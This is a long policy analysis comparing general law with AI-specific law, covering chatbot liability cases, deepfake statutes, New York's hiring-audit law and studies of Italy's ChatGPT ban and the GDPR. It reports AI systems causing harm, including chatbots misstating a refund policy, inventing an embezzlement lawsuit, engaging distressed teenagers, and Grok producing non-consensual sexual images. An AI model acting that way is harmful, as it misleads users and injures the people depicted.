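In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares for travel to a grandmother's funeral. The chatbot wrongly said that a passenger could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

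General law worked well here because the airline's promise was in writing, the loss was easy to calculate, and the tribunal handles small claims online, usually without lawyers. In an ordinary court, legal fees could easily have exceeded C$812. The tribunal didn't need to ask how the chatbot worked, and its decision doesn't bind any other court.

Consumer protection law can also cover exaggerated accuracy claims. Pieces Technologies sold software that summarised patients' records for hospitals, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. To be 95% confident of that rate, testers would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. Texas's attorney general said the figure was probably inaccurate, and in September 2024 the company agreed to explain how it calculates such figures and to warn customers about the product's limits. It paid no penalty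 and denied wrongdoing.

The Texas case was about advertising, so it leaves a large gap in safety protection. A rival that honestly advertised one severe error in every 100 summaries would be selling a much more dangerous product without deceiving anyone. Only a safety rule, or a lawsuit after an injury, would give that company a legal reason to improve.

State attorneys general are using such powers more often. PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026) lists consumer protection, privacy, discrimination and professional licensing laws among their tools. Licensing law could apply to a chatbot that poses as a therapist. In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, under the state's consumer protection law and accused the company of endangering children.

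The FTC has been less consistent. In December 2025 it cancelled its year-old order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews, saying the order burdened AI innovation. As with disparate impact, the government weakened enforcement without changing the statute.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Some of the most serious lawsuits concern teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. Her claims included product liability for defective design.

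American courts have been reluctant to treat words as products. In 1991 an appeals court ruled against two readers who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide, because the ideas in a book aren't a product. If courts treated chatbots like the mushroom guide, families suing over them would lose their product liability claims. Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as speech.

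In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. She wasn't prepared at that stage to call the output speech.

Her distinction will be hard to apply. If a chatbot keeps encouraging a distressed child to talk, the encouragement is expression, but it may also result from a design that rewards long conversations. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court had to decide how the distinction applies.

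Character.AI stopped allowing under-18s to hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. The lawsuits probably contributed, though the company was also facing new laws and bad publicity. One of those laws, in force in California since January 2026, requires companion chatbot makers to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people harmed by violations sue. A family there can rely on a duty written into the statute, whereas Garcia's lawyers had to argue from general legal principles that the company owed one.

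The EU amended general law instead. Its revised product liability directive explicitly defines software, including AI, as a product, and covers products sold from 9 December 2026. This settles whether AI software is a product, a question litigated for more than a year in Garcia, without an AI-specific statute.

### Lies about people and lies about events

Defamation law, which protects people's reputations from false statements, doesn't fit chatbots very well. In 2023 ChatGPT gave a journalist a description of a nonexistent lawsuit accusing Mark Walters, an American radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in May 2025. The judge noted that ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors and that the journalist hadn't believed the story, so it had not harmed Walters. As a public figure, Walters also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about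 it, which is difficult when a program generates the statement and nobody at the company sees it.

The result might be different for a false answer that reaches many people. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI search summary that wrongly said the state's attorney general was suing it. The company says customers cancelled contracts because of the summary. A private business doesn't usually have to meet the stricter test for public figures, and lost contracts are better evidence of damage than a false answer seen by one reader who doubted it.

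Existing law often clearly forbids using AI to deceive others. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Investigators traced it to a political consultant, Steve Kramer. Eight months after the calls, the federal communications regulator fined him $6 million under a law on misleading caller identification. A jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025 after he argued, on grounds unrelated to AI, that the primary wasn't a real election because the national party hadn't approved it.

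Kramer was in the United States and admitted arranging the calls. Around the same time, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what looked like senior colleagues, all of them fake, and then transferred about $25 million to criminals. Fraud law fully covers this, but police had made no arrests when they announced the case. A new offence of fraud by AI wouldn't have helped them identify anyone.

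Some false content breaks no general law. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread online, and American share prices dipped for a few minutes. The picture defamed nobody and would be hard to call fraud unless its maker was trying to profit from the panic. The US Supreme Court held in 2012 that a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. That protection is also an obstacle to state laws against election deepfakes.

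European legislators have more freedom to require labels. The European Commission explains that the AI Act requires labels on deepfakes and software-detectable marks in AI-generated content. Systems already on sale in August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marks, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Someone who wants to start a panic won't add a label voluntarily, so marks built in by developers are more promising, at least until people learn to remove them or use tools that don't add them.

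### Sexual deepfakes before the new laws

Legislators in several countries concluded that existing law wasn't enough to deal with sexual deepfakes. Deepfakes can severely harm the real people they depict, but older laws often assumed that an intimate picture was a photograph of something that had happened. England made it a crime in 2015 to share private sexual photos without consent, but excluded pictures that were sexual only because someone had altered them. Parliament removed that exclusion in a law that took effect in January 2024. In the United States, a 2022 federal statute let people sue over intimate images, but it was written with real images in mind.

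General business law did help against some of the companies selling the tools. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney used California's law on unfair business practices to sue the operators of 16 "nudify" websites, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes. Within a year, ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000. However, an operator can reopen under another name.

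Victims of fake nudes usually care most about getting the pictures removed. Old laws were worst at that, partly because Section 230 protects American platforms from liability for what their users post. In 2023, a classmate shared fake nudes of a 14-year-old Texas girl on Snapchat, and the pictures stayed up for almost nine months.

Her case helped persuade Congress to pass the Take It Down Act in 2025; the House vote was 409 to 2. The act's criminal penalties took effect immediately: up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The 48-hour deadline for platforms, which the FTC enforces, began in May 2026. Because the act covers real images as well as fake ones, it is closer to a repair of general law than to a separate AI law.

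The act punishes sharing a fake nude but not making one, so someone who creates one of a colleague and keeps it private doesn't violate the act. Digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warn that platforms, which have only 48 hours to respond to a complaint, will remove lawful pictures after false complaints. The act sets no penalty for making a false complaint.

### Grok and the EU's two prohibitions

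In late December 2025, users of X found that Grok would undress people in photos on request, and it posted the results publicly. Many of the pictures showed women in transparent bikinis, according to PBS. The Take It Down Act might not apply to some of those, because it covers nudity and sexual acts.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample of 20,000 images. The group also counted images of children in underwear or swimwear, so some may not meet the legal definition of abuse material, though even a small fraction of the estimate would be serious.

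Regulators had plenty of existing law to use. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within about two weeks, and California's attorney general ordered its developer, xAI, to stop. In January, the European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2026) began a GDPR inquiry in February. Italy's data protection authority issued a warning to users of tools such as Grok, according to its annual report (Garante, 2026).

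xAI restricted the feature in January, but the restrictions leaked. In June the magazine Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, as Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports. SpaceX, which owns xAI, told investors that its legal risk from Grok exceeded €460 million. So the threat of existing law was large enough to appear in a prospectus, but it hadn't been enough to clean up the website.

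Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has. X had filed three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act without assessing Grok in any of them. In one, X called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X was already obliged to include Grok, and that a regulator that had insisted on it might have prevented the scandal. In early December 2026, the Commission still hadn't decided the case.

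That account is persuasive for Grok but applies less well to smaller tools. The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act cover only platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU, so they would not apply to a nudify app with 50,000 customers. Before the new ban, no single EU law specifically prohibited such tools, according to Euronews (2026), and regulators had to combine rules on content, privacy and transparency.

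Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited selling or using AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or that generate child sexual abuse material. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) says the bans also cover systems sold without reasonable safety measures against this use, so having built a general image tool is no defence. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

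"Reasonable" will need interpretation. A filter that stops 99.9% of a million attempts still lets through 1,000 images. An engineer might consider that an excellent result, but it does little for the people in those images. The EU ban at least targets the tool's maker, who is easier to find than an anonymous user and can stop many images at once. Lawmakers also agreed on the ban and brought it into force before the Commission finished its case under the older law. But the ban will need the same kind of enforcement, and a supplier that ignores EU authorities, as Clearview does, may ignore it too.

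### Which harms existing law reached

Among cases with a clear starting date, the time to a first penalty, order, judgment or settlement varied widely:

| | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Fake Biden call** | 8 months | $6 million fine, but acquittal in the criminal case |
| **Air Canada's chatbot** | 15 months | Passenger compensated |
| **ChatGPT's launch in Italy** | 23 months | Fine, annulled 16 months later |
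| **Clearview in the EU** | 23 months after press exposure | Orders and fines, which it ignored |
| **Garcia and Character.AI** | 23 months after her son's death | Settlement without a final ruling |
| **Walters and ChatGPT** | 24 months | Walters lost |
| **Rite Aid** | 11 years after first use | Five-year ban, no fine |
| **Grok under EU platform law** | No decision after 11 months | None |

These are prominent cases, so their timelines are weak evidence about the average complaint. The cases do suggest that general law handles AI best in ordinary commercial disputes, where a known company has misled a customer. Enforcement against invasions of privacy came late, and against Clearview it had little effect in Europe. Claims over teenagers harmed by chatbots have led to settlements but have not established a clear legal rule.

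Sexual deepfakes are the best argument here for new legislation, because older statutes did not cover some fake images and gave victims no quick way to get them removed. Anonymous fraud is a poor argument for it, because the conduct is already illegal and the main difficulty for the police is identifying a suspect. A new law is more useful where it imposes a duty on someone the authorities can find, such as the platform that hosts an image or the company that sells the tool.

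## Audits of AI-specific laws in force: hiring tools and election deepfakes

New York City's law on hiring tools and the American state laws on election deepfakes are the AI-specific rules whose effects researchers have measured best. Between them, they mostly put duties on employers and political campaigns, which the authorities can find. Researchers found few signs that the rules had changed behaviour, though in both cases there are reasons they might have missed some.

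### Employers decide whether the New York law covers them

New York City passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, delayed it twice, and began enforcing it in July 2023. It was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers that use the software must get a new independent audit every year, publish its impact ratios, and notify applicants.

The law doesn't forbid biased tools. An employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.5 can publish that figure and keep using the software, although rejected applicants might then sue under ordinary discrimination law.

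The law's definition of a covered tool is unusually narrow. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Suppose the retail chain combines the CV tool's score with a skills test and a recruiter's rating. The chain needs an audit if the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, but not if each counts for a third, even though a low score would hurt the bookkeeper almost as much. Outsiders can't see the weights, so the employer effectively decides whether the law applies.

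### 391 employers and 18 audits

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, asked 155 Cornell University students to look for the audits and notices as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each, searching its website and its pages on two job sites.

| | Employers checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
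|---|---|---|---|
| **Advertising jobs in New York City** | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| **Not advertising jobs there** | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. It is tempting to conclude that about 95% of them broke the law, but an employer could have posted nothing for several reasons:

- It used no hiring software of this kind.
- It used some but gave the score too little weight for the law to apply.
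- It sent its notices by email to people who applied, which the students didn't do.
- It was still looking for an auditor.
- It had never heard of the law, or had an audit and kept it private.

A missing audit is a violation only if the law covered the employer. Compliance with the audit rule was 100% if the law covered only the 18 employers that posted audits, and under 5% if it covered all 391. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't identify the ones that don't, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

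The researchers also asked the employers for corrections by email, and 26 replied. Of those, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and two supplied audits that the students had missed. The remaining employer said it used such tools elsewhere but kept them out of hiring for New York jobs to comply with the law. This is the study's clearest sign that the law changed a company's behavior, though nobody knows whether the company's human recruiters are any fairer than the tools.

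The study took place only about four months after enforcement began, so compliance may have risen since. Its employers recruit from Cornell and tend to offer professional jobs, and compliance may differ in shops and warehouses.

### Audits that look too good

The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8, the usual warning level in discrimination cases. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, and possibly most, have ratios below that level. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had posted a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and removed it before the students began their search.

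Employers with bad audit results will try to avoid publishing them unless the city checks. Publishing the results could help rejected applicants sue, and a large discrimination case can cost far more than the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, which comes to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. The city also has to discover the violation before it can impose the fine.

Auditors may also exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because results for small groups are unreliable. The published reports omitted a fifth of their impact ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. So the figures are poor evidence that hiring tools in New York are fair, and they can't show whether the law has made the tools fairer.

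### What the state's auditors found

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller called the city's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results.

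The 17 are potential violations, not companies, so they don't show that half of the 32 companies broke the law. All 32 had already published audits, so they were probably more careful than average. The comparison is good evidence that the department missed problems in documents it had, but it provides no evidence about the much larger number of employers that posted nothing.

The department mostly waited for complaints and received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology supplier's blog post. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline with 12 calls about hiring tools, and nine never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

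A better helpline would have solved only part of the problem. To make a useful complaint, the bookkeeper would have to know that the retail chain used a tool and that the chain gave the tool's score enough weight for the law to apply. The law requires employers to tell applicants about the tool, but an employer that ignores the audit rule may well ignore the notice rule too. Applicants also can't sue under Local Law 144 themselves.

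Vilda Vera Mayuga, who ran the department at the time, had warned the city council about some of these weaknesses. She said the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for it (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

The department replied to the Comptroller that there was no evidence of widespread violations, which isn't very reassuring because it relied on complaints and received almost none. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly and consult the city's technology office. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare, set up a way to find violations without them, or fully investigate all of the auditors' findings. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff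 concluded that it could and rarely did.

### A tougher department with other priorities

Enforcement may now be changing under Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and took over the department in early 2026. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive investigations and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), he told the council in May that the department could now employ 561 people, more than ever before, although only 409 were in post.

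Levine also listed the department's recent cases, none of which was under Local Law 144. The AI strategy Levine set out in the autumn emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. A new city law, New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, requires research into how automated employment tools affect employees.

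Levine's list included cases in which the department had obtained $5 million from three delivery apps that paid couriers less than the city's minimum rate, and $1.5 million from Dunkin' and Taco Bell franchisees that broke its rules on work schedules. Like Local Law 144, these are narrow rules for particular businesses, and the same department enforces them. But couriers know what they earned and can compare it with the minimum rate, while applicants under Local Law 144 don't know what the software did to them, and the law sets no minimum impact ratio.

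### Twenty-six state laws on election deepfakes

The second test concerns fake political content. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) lists 26 states that passed laws between 2019 and 2025 on AI in elections. Texas and Minnesota ban deceptive AI content shortly before an election, and the other 24 require a label.

The laws vary in scope, timing and penalties. Seventeen are explicitly limited to deceptive content, which in Oregon, for example, means content that gives a reasonable person a materially different impression from the original recording. Many apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election. Breaking the Texas law can mean a year in jail and a $4,000 fine, while in several other states the main remedy is a lawsuit by the candidate.

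Gueorguieva and colleagues collected material from the websites, emails and X accounts of 12,977 candidates who ran for federal, state or city office from 2023 to 2025. They used Pangram, a commercial detector, to find AI-generated text, and an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, to find AI-generated images. These tools flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 text samples and 6.1% of about 105,000 images. The researchers gave each campaign a score from 0 (no detectable AI content) to 1 (only detectable AI content).

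After the researchers adjusted for factors such as party and funding, candidates in states that required labels had scores about 6% higher than candidates in states without a law, and candidates in the two states with bans had scores about 15% higher. This comparison does not show that the laws were counterproductive, because states with laws may differ from the others in other ways. Perhaps they passed laws because their campaigns already used more AI.

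The researchers used a version of difference-in-differences. They compared candidates in the same state before and after its law took effect, and adjusted for the change in other states over the same years. This comparison was possible in the fourteen states that changed status during the period. The researchers had enough material to score about 7,200 of the candidates.

| Candidates | Estimated change in AI score | 95% confidence interval |
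|---|---|---|
| **Federal** | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| **State** | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| **City** | 0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |
| **All together** | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |

The paper reports no measurable overall reduction because the interval for all candidates includes zero. This is consistent with its description of "modestly less" AI content in federal races, where the interval excludes zero, but the federal result is weaker than it looks.

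Almost all the federal candidates ran in November 2024. Only six ran in 2023 and 12 in 2025, all in special elections to fill vacant seats. A state whose federal candidates all ran on the same day provides no before-and-after comparison, so the federal estimate must depend on a few unusual contests. The estimate for state candidates is nearly as large but less precise, so the study doesn't show that federal candidates reacted differently. Gueorguieva and colleagues say that the federal difference is not evidence that the laws caused anyone to change their behaviour.

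### Could the study have detected a successful law?

The overall result is also weak evidence that the laws failed. Campaigns typically scored about 0.06, so an interval from −0.059 to 0.023 is consistent with the laws having either removed nearly all AI content or increased it by more than a third.

A more basic problem is that the laws and the study mostly concern different things. The study counts all detectable AI content, including a policy page that a candidate wrote with a chatbot, which is legal in most of these states. It leaves out both video, the form people worry about most, and advertisements by groups other than the candidates' campaigns.

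If one in 50 of the AI-generated items were deceptive and a law eliminated all of them, the average score would fall from 0.06 to 0.0588. The study's margin of error for all candidates is about 0.04, more than 30 times that change, so a fully effective law would have been indistinguishable from one with no effect.

The image detector's errors add more uncertainty. Gueorguieva and colleagues tested it on 340 images that earlier researchers had labelled, half of them as AI-generated. It missed about 56 of the 170 AI images and wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 others (more than 10%). At that rate, it would have flagged more than the 6.1% of campaign images it did flag, even if no campaign had used AI. It presumably makes fewer mistakes with ordinary campaign photos, but many of the flagged images may still be real. If these mistakes are equally common in states with and without laws, they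 wouldn't create a false effect, but they would make a small real effect harder to detect.

The researchers also checked 505 X posts with flagged images and found no AI labels, and a search of the campaign websites found one disclosure. Candidates have a motive to leave labels off, since experiments suggest that voters trust labelled material less. But most of these laws require a label only if the content is deceptive, and the researchers didn't try to judge that. As with the New York employers that posted nothing, a missing label doesn't establish a violation.

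Researchers could get closer to an answer by collecting campaign videos, having people judge which are deceptive, and checking whether the deceptive ones carry labels more often once a law applies. The nine laws that aren't explicitly limited to deception would also be a fairer test of this study's method, because they cover more of the content the study counts.

### Judges and free speech

Judges blocked some of these laws before they could have much effect. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a fake campaign ad that used an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her record. California's governor said such videos should be illegal. In September he signed AB 2839, which let people sue over deceptive AI content about candidates, and Kohls challenged it immediately.

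About two weeks later, a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked almost all of the law. It required a label even on parodies, in letters as large as the largest text in the video. On Kohls's video, the label would have filled the screen. Mendez accepted that deepfakes could harm elections but thought the law restricted far more speech than it needed to. He struck the law down in August 2025. He also rejected a companion law that made large platforms remove or label such content, because it conflicted with Section 230.

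The ruling also affects the candidate study. Gueorguieva and colleagues list AB 2839 as California's law and date it from January 2024, so they appear to count Californian candidates that November as regulated. But the court had suspended most of the law before election day. Counting an inactive law as active makes it harder to detect any effect of the laws in force.

In early 2026 a federal judge in Hawaii struck down the state's election deepfake law after a challenge by the Babylon Bee, a satirical website. A federal appeals court refused to block Minnesota's ban in 2025, but for reasons specific to the people who challenged it. Kohls labelled his videos as parodies, so the ban didn't threaten him, and a state legislator who joined him had waited too long to ask for urgent relief. The decision left open whether the ban is constitutional, and X has brought its own challenge.

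Mendez partly sided with existing law, pointing out that people could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement, and that these remedies restrict less speech. Suing is reasonable for a candidate who wants compensation, but it is a poor remedy for one who appears in a fake video a week before the vote, because a defamation case can take years.

The free-speech problem would also remain if legislators wrote these laws without mentioning AI. A general ban on misleading political videos would cover even more speech, so judges would probably be at least as hostile to it. A rule against a specific lie, such as a false date for the election, has a better chance of surviving in court, whether or not it mentions AI.

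### Bad drafting or a bad idea?

Much of what went wrong in New York could have happened under a law that had nothing to do with AI. Any rule is likely to fail if companies decide in private whether it covers them and the agency in charge waits for complaints from people who can't see the violation. Wright and colleagues suggest several repairs:

- The law could cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer gives the result.
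- Employers could file their audits in a common format in one public register.
- Legislators could set a minimum impact ratio, although any such number would be somewhat arbitrary.

Even with these changes, an employer that used a tool and filed nothing would look the same as one that had no tool. The city could close this gap by making every large employer declare each year whether it uses such software. It could then check a sample of the answers and punish false ones, without waiting for an applicant to complain. This would burden honest employers very little, but the department would need staff who could recognise a covered tool.

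Critics of AI-specific law can fairly say that some of these problems came from regulating AI specifically. The city needed a definition that covered CV-ranking models but not spreadsheets, and the one it chose let employers easily avoid the law. It also assigned enforcement to an agency that knew little about the subject. Ordinary discrimination law has neither weakness, because it applies to the retail chain's decision however much the chain relied on the score. But applicants need evidence to bring a claim, and the missing audits were supposed to provide some.

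Repeal would therefore remove a possible source of evidence without strengthening discrimination law, but the present version produces too little evidence to help applicants much. Colorado may soon have the same drafting problem. Its new law applies from January 2027 to tools that "materially influence" an important decision, and employers will be the first to judge whether their own tools do.

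## Natural experiments: what regulation did to investment, patents and productivity

Researchers studied New York's hiring law and the deepfake laws to find out whether a rule changes the conduct it targets. Economists have paid more attention to the side effects of regulation, such as lost investment, fewer new products and lower output. They look for natural experiments and usually analyse them with difference-in-differences.

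Suppose a new rule takes effect in one country. Investors made 100 deals a month there before the rule and 90 after it, while in a neighbouring country the number rose from 100 to 110. A before-and-after comparison puts the effect at −10 deals a month. Difference-in-differences also subtracts the neighbour's change: (90 − 100) − (110 − 100) = −20.

That answer is right if deals would have risen by 10 in both countries without the rule. It is wrong if the neighbour was having a boom of its own. It is also wrong if the rule led investors to move 10 deals across the border, because each of those deals counts twice, as a loss in one country and a gain in the other.

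### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and the company switched ChatGPT off there until 28 April. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, point out that the order came as a surprise and that the regulator acted for privacy reasons, not economic ones. Both facts make the ban a good natural experiment.

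The earliest study appeared while the ban was still in force. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a code-sharing website. They reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered.

That headline figure covers only "releases", meaning finished versions of a program that other people can install, and only those by developers who listed an employer or other organisation in their profile. On a normal day about 24 in 1,000 of these developers published a release, and the ban reduced that by about 12, with a margin of error from about 2 to about 22. Broader measures of output didn't change significantly, and neither did releases by developers who listed no organisation. Searches for tools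 that hide a user's location jumped in Italy, so Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that developers had spent the lost time getting around the ban.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It covered more than 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison countries, and compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it. Overall output didn't change significantly, though Italian developers closed fewer "issues", which are reports of bugs and other tasks.

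The new paper also found a difference by experience. Among people who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, the chance of producing anything on a given day rose by 8% or 9%, and projects accepted a larger share of the code these developers proposed. So less experienced developers seem to have worked better without ChatGPT, possibly because they had been relying on wrong answers or because the chatbot had distracted them. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were incorrect and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

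A third study reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for about four months, including Italy's whole ban and the four weeks after it. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, and that productivity fell most among beginners. Developers also took up fewer new programming languages. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to judge the effect because software projects go through repeated cycles of design, coding and testing.

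This is a reasonable objection, although unrelated differences between countries also have more time to affect the results of a longer study. Together, the papers are much more consistent with a modest loss over four weeks than with a halving of output. The loss might have been larger if the ban had been harder to evade, or if GitHub's AI coding assistant, Copilot, had not remained available throughout. Chatbots have become far better at programming since 2023, so a similar ban would probably reduce output more today.

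### The ban and share prices

Bertomeu and colleagues looked at the stock market. They matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 similar firms in the rest of the EU and the UK. In both groups, they compared firms in the industries most exposed to ChatGPT, such as information and professional services, with less exposed firms.

- Outside Italy, exposed firms' shares did 4.7 percentage points better than other firms' shares during the ban.
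- In Italy, exposed firms did about 4 points worse.
- The difference between these two gaps is −4.0 − 4.7 = −8.7, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of about 9%.

More than half of the 9% therefore comes from the success of exposed firms in other countries. Counting that success is legitimate if Italian firms would have shared in it without the ban, but the result doesn't mean that their share prices fell by 9%.

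Four weeks without ChatGPT can't have done that much direct damage. A company valued at 15 times its annual profit would lose about 0.5% of its value if it made no profit for four weeks. Investors may have feared longer restrictions on AI in Italy, or been reacting to something else. Exposed firms' shares didn't rebound noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which Bertomeu and colleagues think could reflect continuing uncertainty about privacy rules. They found no significant effect on the Italian market as a whole.

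Their evidence on financial analysts is more convincing because it compares people who followed the same companies. During the ban, the chance that analysts based in Italy issued any forecast for an Italian firm fell by about 11% compared with analysts based abroad.

The Italian studies estimate what access to ChatGPT was worth in early 2023, not the cost of an AI statute. A privacy regulator imposed the ban under the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, and the order removed the product from the whole country overnight. AI laws mostly let firms keep selling a product if they meet certain conditions. For example, a retail chain that has to commission a bias audit still has its CV tool while it waits for the results. The studies are therefore most relevant to the rare case in which a regulator orders a product off the market. The ban also shows that existing law can be as drastic as any AI-specific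 rule.

### American investors and the GDPR

The GDPR began to apply on 25 May 2018. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 2014 to 2019 to compare venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in return for shares.

| Change in EU deals relative to US deals | Number of deals | Amount invested |
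|---|---|---|
| **Led by US investors** | −20.6% | −13.2% |
| **By EU investors** | −13.0% (not significant) | −4.5% (not significant) |

*Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (NBER, 2025) estimates the loss of American investment at about $1.6 billion a year, based on data from 97,717 deals. Companies that worked with data and companies raising money for the first time lost the most. The effect weakened over time, which suggests that investors partly adapted.

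Jia and colleagues think the main problem was uncertainty. In 2018 nobody could be sure which products complied, because courts hadn't yet interpreted the law's general principles, and many large platforms that startups depended on announced their own plans only around the deadline. An investor in California would find it harder to judge these risks than one in Berlin. Consistent with this, American investors more often joined deals led by a European investor.

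The comparison has the weakness described in the example of the two countries. If the GDPR led an American fund to back a startup in Boston instead of one in Berlin, the estimate would count the deal twice. A boom in American startups for other reasons would also look like a European loss. An earlier paper by three of the same economists reduces the first concern. It found a drop relative to both the United States and the rest of the world, according to INFORMS, which published it.

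A revised version of the transatlantic paper, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), deals with the second. It uses a "triple difference", which also compares industries that depend heavily on data with those that don't, so an American boom that lifted all industries equally would cancel out. The revised estimate is that funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2%, in relative terms, in the European industries most exposed to the law.

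This is fairly good evidence that the GDPR changed who invested in European startups, but weaker evidence about how much money the startups received. If a startup would have raised money only from Americans but added a European investor because of the GDPR, the revised estimate counts its round as lost, even though the startup was still funded.

### A third of the apps

The most dramatic estimate of the GDPR's harm comes from Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by 47%. In their economic model, the long-run loss of new apps reduces consumers' benefit from apps by about a third, leaving aside any gain in privacy.

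The GDPR applies to any app that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever its developer is based, so Janßen and colleagues had trouble finding unaffected apps to serve as a control group in a standard difference-in-differences analysis. They mainly compared the same store before and after the law took effect. Other events in 2018 could therefore have affected the result.

A 2022 reply from the University of Oxford points out that Google was at the same time carrying out the first big clean-up in its store's ten-year history, removing apps that were out of date or lacked a privacy policy. The number of apps in the store fell by about 600,000 between late March and the end of April, before the GDPR applied. Janßen and colleagues theorize that existing apps should leave when the law takes effect and not earlier, but their data are quarterly, so they can't tell a fall in April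 from one in June. The number of apps in Apple's store fell only slightly that year, continuing a decline that had begun in 2016.

The claim that a third of apps left because of the GDPR is therefore doubtful. The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because it also happened in Apple's store, where Google's clean-up can't explain it. Developers had been launching roughly 200,000 apps a quarter in each store, and by late 2018 that number had halved in both. A maturing market might explain part of the fall.

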